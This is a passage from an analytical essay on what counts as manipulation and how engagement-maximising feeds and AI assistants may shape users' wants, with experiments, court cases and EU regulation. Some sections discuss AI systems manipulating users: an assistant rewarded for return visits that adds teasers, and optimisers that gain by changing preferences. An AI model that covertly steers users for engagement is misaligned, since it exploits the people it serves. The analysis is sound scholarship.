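- An emotion should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most.

Manipulating people, then, means trying to make them fall further short of these ideals than they already do. The relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator accepts, so a salesman who sincerely thinks that a useless app cures insomnia does not manipulate Maya by praising it, but one who knows it doesn't work does. Anne Barnhill adds that falling short in this way is typically not in the target's interest.

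The best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to make Othello believe something false, focus on the wrong things and become murderously jealous. An example from Noggle is closer to advertising. Jack wants to spend the holidays with his family, so he reminds his partner Jill that she may lose her job, because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. The risk may be real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

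Emotional blackmail is the main counterexample. If a man threatens to end a friendship unless his friend lends him money, the friend now has a real reason to lend it. The friend may weigh this reason accurately and feel nothing inappropriate, yet most people would say the man manipulated him.

**Pressure.** On one account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave this account in a 1986 book on informed consent, and blackmail is its natural starting point. They imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could refuse, so this is not coercion, but refusing would be awkward and difficult.

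Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so manipulation can't always be pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation. Others define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which fits the cases but does not explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes, since people who yield to pressure act against their own better judgement. But the friend who lends the money under pressure may not be making a mistake.

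Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In one of his examples, retold by Jongepier and Klenk, a politician does not care about the environment but finds that her voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters' reasoning is sound, but she would have argued for anything that won votes.

Massimo Renzo locates the fault in what happens to the target. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Iago is again a good example, because his plan depends on Othello drawing conclusions from what he sees. Gorin's politician does not seem to be a manipulator on this view, because her voters respond correctly to good reasons.

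Both versions face a difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there are many kinds of reason. At midnight Maya has a reason to sleep, and she also wants to know how a story ends. Whether a feed that keeps her awake interferes with her response to reasons depends on which of these counts.

**Indifference.** Michael Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) that manipulators choose a means of influence because it is effective, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares them to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who, unlike liars, do not care whether what they say is true. Klenk first called this indifference carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made readers think of lazy people, when manipulators are often clever schemers. Iago, for example, plans with great care but is indifferent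 to whether Othello has any good reason to be jealous.

This account covers Iago, the guilt trip, the nagging teenager and Gorin's politician, more of the cases than any other account. But it may cover too much, such as Jones's cologne, which he chose because it works and which reveals no reason to find him attractive. Klenk could answer that daters do not owe each other reasons here, but he would then have to say where people do owe each other reasons, which Jongepier and Klenk acknowledge is an open question.

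### Four product features

Whether a feature counts as manipulative depends heavily on which account of manipulation one adopts, as four common features show. Suppose Maya's feed loads more items whenever she nears the bottom. Her language app counts how many days in a row she has practised, and takes away points she has earned if she misses a day. An accurate advertisement for the sleep app reaches her late at night because a system has inferred from her activity that she feels low. Her assistant suggests a next question below its answer about sleep. The verdicts in the table come from applying the philosophers' definitions, and the philosophers themselves might dispute some of the verdicts.

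| Account | Endless scroll | Streak with a penalty | Advertisement timed to low mood | Suggested next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Doubtful, since she can easily notice it | No | Yes | Only if she cannot tell why it appears |
| Trickery | Yes, if the designer wants to tempt her past her bedtime | Only if the loss seems worse than it is | Probably | Only if it draws her to something irrelevant |
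| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Interference with reasons | Yes, if the aim is to keep her from noticing when to stop | Disputable | Yes | Only if the aim is to distract her |
| Indifference | Depends on why the designer chose it | Depends on why the designer chose it | Almost certainly | Depends on why the designer chose it |

The hidden-influence and pressure accounts conflict most sharply over the streak and the advertisement. The streak is manipulative under the pressure account because it pushes users hard, but not under the hidden-influence account, because it hides nothing. The verdicts are reversed for the advertisement, which applies no pressure but conceals why it appears when it does.

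Maya's streak, however, may be less open than it looks. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The drivers could read the message, but the $330 target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's well-documented preoccupation with goals. If manipulation only has to hide the weakness it exploits, Uber's message and Maya's streak may both count as manipulation.

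The penalty is also hard to classify because the threat of losing points gives Maya a new reason to practise, and she responds to it sensibly. Renzo could object that she has reason to practise Spanish but is doing it for the wrong reason, to save her points, though people often motivate themselves this way, for instance by paying for a gym in advance. The penalty looks worse if she practises only because the points have come to seem more important to her than they are, in which case it would also be trickery.

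Jack makes Jill anxious, whereas the advertiser only waits until Maya feels low. On Noggle's account, the advertiser is still manipulating Maya if they chose the hour hoping she would want something that she would not think worth the money during the day. An advertiser who believed that the app helps people most on bad nights would not be manipulating her.

Suggested questions are the feature that users of AI assistants meet most often, and whether they count as manipulation varies the most from case to case. A suggestion about caffeine is relevant to Maya's sleep. ChatGPT's offer to list famous people who had had heart valve operations, made to the TechRadar writer, was hardly relevant, and would count as trickery if somebody had intended it to distract. On Klenk's account, if one company kept a question because it helped people understand the answer, and another kept an identically worded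 question because it lengthened conversations, only the second might be manipulating Maya. This distinction seems sensible, but Maya cannot tell from her screen why a company kept the question.

Perhaps no single definition is possible. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits every case, and that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Barnhill concludes from this that we should identify the particular feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. For the streak, that feature is the penalty, and for the advertisement, it is the use of Maya's mood. Both complaints are clear enough to assess without first settling what "manipulation" means.

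### The objection that influence is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often point out that some influence is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Similarly, a feed has to show some item first, and an assistant has to end its answer somehow. If any design will influence Maya, choosing the influence deliberately may seem innocent.

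The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Jones is going to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones would have bumped the man anyway, but this does not excuse what he did.

The example shows that a deliberate choice of influence is not excused just because some influence is unavoidable, but it does not show that every such choice is wrong. Jones has to stand somewhere, and nobody would object if he picked the spot where he would bump the fewest people. Similarly, a designer who orders a feed by what users say they want from it chooses an influence on purpose. Whether such a choice is wrong depends on its aim and method. The objection that influence is unavoidable also does not apply to everything in the table, since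 a designer does not have to end an answer with a question or take points away from a person who skips a day of Spanish.

### Systems without intentions

All these examples involve a person who wants something from another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case without such a person, in which an algorithm tries out different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whichever increases some behaviour, such as purchases or time spent. It could easily end up with influences that we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them, even though nobody did and the algorithm presumably has no intentions.

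Philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation requires. Marcia Baron imagines someone apologizing to a friend for manipulating her, but saying that she did not mean to and had no idea she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that people cannot manipulate each other by accident. But Baron does not think a manipulator must intend to lead anyone astray. She thinks it is enough to aim at getting the other person to do something and to be reckless about how. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and giving them seems manipulative, even though Joan does not consciously intend to cause guilt.

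Even Joan has a mind. Some philosophers say that systems without one manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is only manipulation-like. Klenk instead asks what has happened to the person. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief about his wife would still be wrong with it. If the belief had come from a bad dream, it would be just as false and the outcome just as tragic, but nobody would say that Othello had been manipulated. Klenk concludes that the difference is an injustice, such as a violation of Othello's claim to the truth, and argues that technology can cause injustices whether or not it has intentions.

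Carroll and colleagues, writing about machines from the start, avoid a single definition and describe four dimensions along which a system's behaviour can vary.

**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its training score. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It is also not strictly necessary, because an untrained system could in principle do something manipulative by chance.

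**Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect its objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about consciousness. They want to separate a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that stumbles on a trick once while exploring. One definition they cite, from Henry Ashton, has four parts:

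1. The system could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

Under these conditions, an assistant may not intend an outcome that its training rewarded. Suppose training rewarded answers after which users came back the next day, but the finished assistant cannot find out whether Maya comes back. On Ashton's definition, it does not intend her return, even if training has made it very good at bringing her back.

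**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably required for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The streak makes this hard to accept. Maya may know exactly how the streak works and resent it every evening, but she can delete the app whenever she likes, so "coercion" is too strong a word. It is also unclear whether covertness requires her to be unaware of how the system works, of how it was trained, or that a system is involved at all.

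**Harm.** On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this to Maya means comparing her with how she would have been if she had received only Reply A, which nobody can observe. Comparing her with herself a year ago doesn't solve the problem, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. But by that definition, a program that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' knowledge is manipulating them.

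Reply D shows that a case can meet some of the dimensions without meeting others. If training rewards return visits, the assistant has an incentive to produce Maya's nightly habit, though it may have no intent in Ashton's sense. Maya can see the teasers but not what causes them. Whether they harm her depends largely on how much sleep she is losing. Someone who required all four dimensions would probably not call the reply manipulative, but someone who required only an incentive and some harm might well do so.

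### Where the blame belongs

The designer is the most natural person to blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for its safety even when it behaves unpredictably. Designers choose the objective, can test the results, and usually work for whoever profits. On a view like Baron's or Klenk's, they can be to blame without having meant to manipulate anyone, if they set a system to increase some behaviour and took too little care over how it would do so.

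The case for blaming the system is that it may use a trick no designer thought of, and that future systems may actually plan such tricks. Calling the system manipulative is useful because it identifies what needs fixing. But when people blame someone, they ordinarily expect that person to understand the complaint and perhaps to feel sorry, and there is little reason to expect either from a program that selects notifications.

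There may also be nobody to blame. A chapter by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, treats manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as emergent, meaning that it cannot be traced to any individual's explicit or implicit intentions. One team picks the metric, another writes the ranking code, a third runs the tests, and users supply the clicks. ChatGPT's teasers may have been an accident of this kind.

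This excuse works only until the company learns of the influence, for example from user complaints or an internal test. After that, keeping the influence is a decision. The excuse is also weaker if the company had good reason to expect the problem and did not look for it. So in most cases the designer's side, more often the company than any one engineer, seems to deserve most of the blame, though more for keeping the influence than for its first appearance.

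### Manipulation that benefits its target

Few philosophers believe that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. If it were, there would be nothing wrong with manipulating people for their own good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Most people would think he was right to do it, all things considered, but they would also think it better if he had found an honest way that worked equally well. If so, his manipulation is still wrong to some extent, although Tonya's safety outweighs the wrong.

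It is hard to say what Irving did wrong. He did not harm Tonya, and he did not defeat her autonomy overall, since he helped her keep to her own decision. (It is also disputed whether manipulation always takes away people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.) Perhaps the wrong is that he reduced her autonomy for an evening, which matters even if she gained more later.

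Renzo argues that Irving wrongs Tonya by using her ability to reason to produce the result he has chosen. Even if that result is her happiness, he is not treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Claudia Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason serves them as well as a good one.

Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. In her view, it is wrong only when it infringes some other right, such as a right not to be deceived. Cohen thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. These views would justify much everyday tact, but they offer a weaker defense to a company whose product misleads its customers, because misleading them infringes a right on almost any account.

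Patricia Greenspan's suggestion is perhaps the most useful for products. She holds that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary between relationships. A poker player may mislead an opponent, but an accountant may not mislead a client about taxes. Maya expects a billboard to promote whatever its owner sells, but when she asks an assistant for advice, she expects advice that serves her interests.

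Suppose Reply C exaggerated the evidence for the sleep app because the app's maker was paying, but the app works so well that Maya sleeps soundly for a year. She is better off, and on balance she might choose to go through it again. But she asked for advice so that she could judge for herself what to do, and the exaggeration distorted her judgement. Her good result was also partly luck, because she would have received the same reply if the maker of a useless app had paid instead.

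## How attention-maximising products create demand for themselves

Hayek thought it obvious that no single producer could determine what people want. In 1961, when he was writing, an advertiser showed everybody the same page and counted the sales afterwards. A video feed can show each user something different, record within seconds whether it held their attention, and choose the next item accordingly. Evidence on whether this gives a company anything like the power Hayek ruled out comes partly from how the products work and partly from experiments that get people to use them less.

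### From a cue to a habit

Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a manual for designers, gives the best-known account of how a product becomes a habit. It describes a four-step cycle that a user repeats until the product hardly needs promoting.

1. A cue prompts her. The phone buzzes because a friend has posted something.
2. She does something easy. One tap opens the app, and a video starts to play before she has chosen one.
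3. She gets an unpredictable reward. Most of the videos are dull and a few are very funny, and she cannot tell which kind is next. B. F. Skinner found that animals work most persistently for food when it comes after a varying number of attempts.
4. She stores something in the app. She follows accounts, saves clips and leaves comments, which make the next visit more rewarding and give other people a reason to reply. Their replies become new cues.

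After enough repetitions, Maya no longer needs the buzz to prompt her. Boredom or lying awake is enough to make her open the app before she has decided to.

None of these steps is sinister in itself. Two people who write each other letters go through all four, since the post arrives, an envelope is easy to open, the news is unpredictable, and a reply brings another letter. But no third party is adjusting their letters to make them write more often. A company can test many versions of a notification and keep whichever brings the most people back. (Eyal's examples are mostly products that succeeded, so they give little idea of how many others followed the same steps and failed.)

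### Ranking by predicted engagement

The software behind a feed also has to select which video to show Maya. Typically it estimates, for each video, how likely she is to watch to the end, press "like" or leave a comment. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each video and sorts the videos by their totals.

In an example with invented numbers, a ranking system gives finishing a video a weight of 1 and commenting a weight of 5. Maya has a 30% chance of finishing a calm video about sleep and a 2% chance of commenting on it, which gives a score of 0.4. She has a 50% chance of finishing a video of two celebrities quarrelling and a 10% chance of commenting, which gives a score of 1.0, so the system shows her the quarrel first. The score does not include whether she will be glad she watched it. Her viewing then becomes data for the next ranking,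 which will probably contain more quarrels. This calculation treats her tastes as fixed, but a ranking system can also raise its scores by changing them.

### Four writers on persuasive design

B. J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist, was a founder of the field of persuasive technology. His *Persuasive Technology* (2003) gave designers a vocabulary for changing behaviour with computers and warned about the ethics of doing so. In his later model, people act when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. A designer can therefore get more people to act by making the action easier, without increasing their motivation. Autoplay, for example, can keep a viewer watching for longer without making them want the videos any more than before.

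Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued in his essay *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds* (2016) that whoever writes a menu controls the choice, because people seldom ask what the menu leaves out. He compared checking a phone to pulling the lever of a slot machine. James Williams, also formerly of Google, thinks people lose more than time. *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) describes three kinds of harm: distraction from a task, distraction from the life a person means to lead, and damage to the capacities, such as reflection, that a person needs to work out what to want.

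Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies collect more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, turn it into predictions and sell the predictions to other businesses. In her account, companies end up steering people because the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it.

Experimenters can test much of what Harris says by removing a feature. Williams's deepest worry is harder to test because it concerns a capacity that is hard to observe, as does Sneddon's account of autonomy. Zuboff explains why a company would want to steer its users, but not how well it succeeds.

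### Two selves and one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain even if companies stopped putting profit first, contrary to what Zuboff's account suggests. They compare a platform to a well-meaning host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, when she was hoping that somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

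In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and watches one item after another. Each item has a probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness, of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

While the reflective self is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they could be doing instead.

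A session then has two phases. Interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. After that the user would like to leave but may be unable to, and watches a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. So:

- expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected value is negative, it doesn't, and both figures are zero.

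Suppose that for Maya *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and that the company can change only the moreishness of its videos.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Value to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra item lowers the session's value by 1, because Maya watches all the extra items after she has stopped enjoying them. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the day she deleted the app. This matches the familiar case of the heavy user who suddenly announces she is leaving for good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

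Suppose the company instead makes videos that hold Maya's real interest for longer, with no moreishness, so that *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.93. Her sessions again average 14 items, but they are worth 7 to her rather than 1. The company cannot tell from the average session length which change it has made.

Reducing moreishness to zero is not always best either, because gripping videos are often better. Suppose an item's average value rises in step with moreishness, from 1.5 when *p* is 0 towards 1.9 as *p* approaches 1. Maya then does best when *p* is 0.5. She watches 11 items and gets a value of 6, which is more than she gets when *p* is 0. Session length keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, where she watches between 18 and 19 items and gets no value from them.

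The company in the model is trying to make Maya happy, but it mistakes what she does for what she wants. All of this can therefore happen without greed, though a profit motive could make it worse.

In the model, a product can also get people to use it much more without giving them any new want. Maya's preferences are the same in every row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues note that moreishness leaves out part of what people mean by addiction, namely that past use changes how much a person gets from later use. They also stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is close to Frankfurt's test of approval. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spending an evening on silly videos would dispute the right-hand column.

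### Paying people to use their phones less

Longer use can therefore have several explanations. Maya may have a new want, she may have a stronger habit, so that past use makes the next use more likely, or the product may only have redirected her choice by showing her something different while her wants and habits stayed the same. These explanations overlap somewhat, because a habit is also a disposition to choose, and a product that strengthens one has to that extent created a want. But when the product goes away, a redirected choice should end at once, whereas a habit should fade gradually.

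Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment that can distinguish between these. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group got $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. A separate random draw decided who could set daily time limits, which in most cases they could not override immediately.

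The bonus for using the apps less cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it was being paid. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, about a third of the original reduction. In the three weeks after that, they used them 12 minutes a day less, about a fifth. The initial reduction shows only that people respond to money, but the lasting reduction is the clearest evidence that such products create demand for themselves. The likely explanation is habit, which works in both directions, so time spent on the apps today also increases demand for them next week.

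People knew this about themselves but mostly did not act on it. They predicted their app use after the bonus fairly accurately. The experimenters announced the bonus three weeks before it began, so anyone who took habit into account should have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. People cut down early very little, if at all. The response was 12% of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who plan fully for their own habits.

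People who could set time limits on the apps used the apps 22 minutes a day less over twelve weeks, a fall of 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set limits tight enough to matter and kept them through the last weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. These choices express second-order desires. They show a conflict between wants, much like the one between Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves, but they do not show that the apps had given anybody a new want.

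Allcott and colleagues combine the two effects in a model and estimate that people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes they observed because each minute of unwanted use also strengthens the habit. They caution that the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, that participants had chosen to join through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably made the limits work better than they would in ordinary life.

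The experiment also does not show that designers created that 31% of use. People have trouble with self-control around cake too, and because the experiment did not change the apps themselves, it could not separate the effect of autoplay and notifications from the effect of friends and videos being enjoyable.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, describes an earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook altogether. It randomly assigned some of about 2,700 American users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. People who left knew less about the news and held somewhat less polarised views on policy. They were also slightly happier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some weeks after they were free to return, they were still using Facebook's mobile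 app about a fifth less than the control group. This again fits a habit that weakens with disuse, though some people may have learned that they missed Facebook less than they had expected.

### What the price of quitting measures

Economists who defend free online services can point to how much people say they would need to be paid to give them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, found that the median Facebook user wanted roughly $40 to $50 to go without it for a month. The median respondent wanted over $17,000 to go without search engines for a year. If people value a service this highly and pay nothing for it, it seems odd to say that it exploits them.

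This argument treats the price of quitting as a measure of benefit. But someone can be better off with an account than without one and still be worse off than if the platform had never existed, as with Maya's sleep app.

Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2023) tried to make both comparisons in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about an offer in which other students at the university would deactivate too. On average, the students would pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

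The natural explanation is that the platform makes it unpleasant to be the only one without an account. TikTok therefore creates part of a student's want for it by keeping her friends on it. Of the experiments on quitting, this one comes closest to showing a new want in the strict sense, since many of these students would apparently prefer a world in which the platform did not exist. The effect is an example of what Galbraith called emulation, and the experiment measures it in money. It can happen without anyone manipulating the students. The telephone must once have had a similar effect on people whose friends had one, although few people would have paid to abolish it.

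The finding does not undermine the $17,000 figure for search engines. People don't search the web to avoid being left out, and there is little reason to think that students would pay to have everyone stop. Free online services are too varied to judge as a single category.

### Altered feeds and advertising

The experiments on quitting compare using an app with not using it, so they provide little evidence about the effects of ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the tweets those people would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side.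 Readers also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them.

This is a redirected choice, because the algorithm found posts that held people's attention but that they did not say they wanted when researchers asked. The result also slightly weakens the safety argument's fourth premise, since asking users was enough to reveal the gap between engagement and satisfaction. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they preferred, there was less anger and hostility, but the new ranking may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

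Sceptics can cite a much larger experiment from the same year. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram, and moved a random group of them to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms but did not measurably change their political attitudes.

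Two later experiments complicate this. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the intervention lasted only ten days.

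Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. People who moved in the other direction did not show the reverse changes, apparently because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, mostly those of conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off.

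If this is right, it may partly explain the result from 2020. Facebook and Instagram had been ranking posts by algorithm for years, so turning the algorithm off could not undo any effects it had already had. The followed accounts also closely match the fourth step of Eyal's cycle, in which the user stores something that shapes later visits. This is the best evidence from the feed experiments of a lasting change in what people choose. But it concerns political accounts on one platform, and relates only indirectly to how much people want to use the platform itself.

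The sceptics' case is stronger for advertising. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how the sales of 288 consumer brands in the United States responded to television advertising. Doubling advertising raised the typical brand's sales by only about 1%, and more than 80% of the brands lost money on their last dollar of advertising. The advertising budgets that impressed Galbraith may partly show that firms often waste money.

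Many of the extra sales probably also come from people switching from one brand of soup to another, which is again a redirected choice. But the estimates measure what happens when an established brand advertises a little more or less, so they cannot measure how decades of advertising have affected people's ideas of what a kitchen or a holiday should be like, the effect Lippke complained about.

The evidence for strong effects is best for time spent and habit, weaker for opinions, and weakest for the desire to buy a particular product. Phillips's reply to critics of advertising, that they overestimate its power, seems roughly right for advertisements for products like soup, but less so for feeds.

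### Addictive design in American courts

A court can rule on addictive design without deciding whether Maya's want for an app is new. In the first of the American test cases, jurors had to decide whether Meta and Google had been negligent and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming a user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Jurors were told to ignore what the posts and videos contained, because Section 230, an American law, shields companies from liability for what their users post.

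Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes, including a turbulent home life. Google's YouTube said that it was closer to television than to social media, and that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of one minute a day. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies on every count. It decided that they had known their design was dangerous and had failed to warn of the risks, and it assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The award, including punitive damages, was $6 million (Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

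No other individual's test case in Los Angeles has reached a verdict. The second trial ended on 2 November 2026, two days before opening statements, when Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers. They had already settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) also reports that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies. Thousands of cases remain. In May, CNA's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* counted more than 3,300 in California's state courts and 2,400 in federal court. The next group of test cases is due in March 2027, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuits over alleged addictive Snapchat design*.

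The states have obtained larger sums and, more importantly, design changes. In August 2026 Meta ended a federal trial in Oakland by agreeing to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. Later reports give a total of about $18 billion for nearly every state and territory, $5 billion of which depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The changes for children include a hard cap on daily use, enforced pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

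Several of these terms match steps of the habit cycle. Stopping notifications removes a cue, and limiting "like" counts removes part of the unpredictable reward. The cap resembles the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, except that a child does not choose it. None of the terms Ortutay lists would stop Meta from ranking by predicted engagement.

A settlement is also weak evidence about the facts, since companies settle to avoid costs and testimony as well as to avoid losing. New Mexico pursued its own case over young people's mental health and sexual exploitation, and won. A court there ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platform safer, according to L.A. Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). (The $25 billion is a separate penalty, for misleading statements on privacy and related matters, and Meta plans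 to appeal.)

### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay put users into "autopilot mode". Computer Weekly reports in *European Commission* that the Commission asked TikTok to disable such features over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

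On 6 November the Commission made a further preliminary finding, against TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. The Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) explains in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said that such videos could seem harmless one at a time but did damage through repetition. They also said that TikTok's remedies fail, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

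The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. Milli and colleagues ranked tweets in a similar way, with mixed results. Stated preferences have another weakness, which is that a user whose feed is full of extreme dieting might sincerely ask for more of it.

Neither finding is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and contest it. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. In September, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could leave a loophole, since a platform could add one other signal to its ranking and give it hardly any weight.

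## Why an optimising system can gain by changing what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist and AI safety writer Stuart Russell considers an algorithm that maximises clicks. He argues that changing people's preferences so that their clicks become more predictable works better than simply showing them things they like to click on. He therefore thinks the usual complaint about engagement ranking, that a feed finds out what people like and serves them too much of it, understates the problem. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what evidence there is for it.

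Russell is right that a system could score better by changing what people want, and this can be shown mostly with arithmetic. The evidence that real systems do this is much weaker.

### Why predictable users earn more clicks

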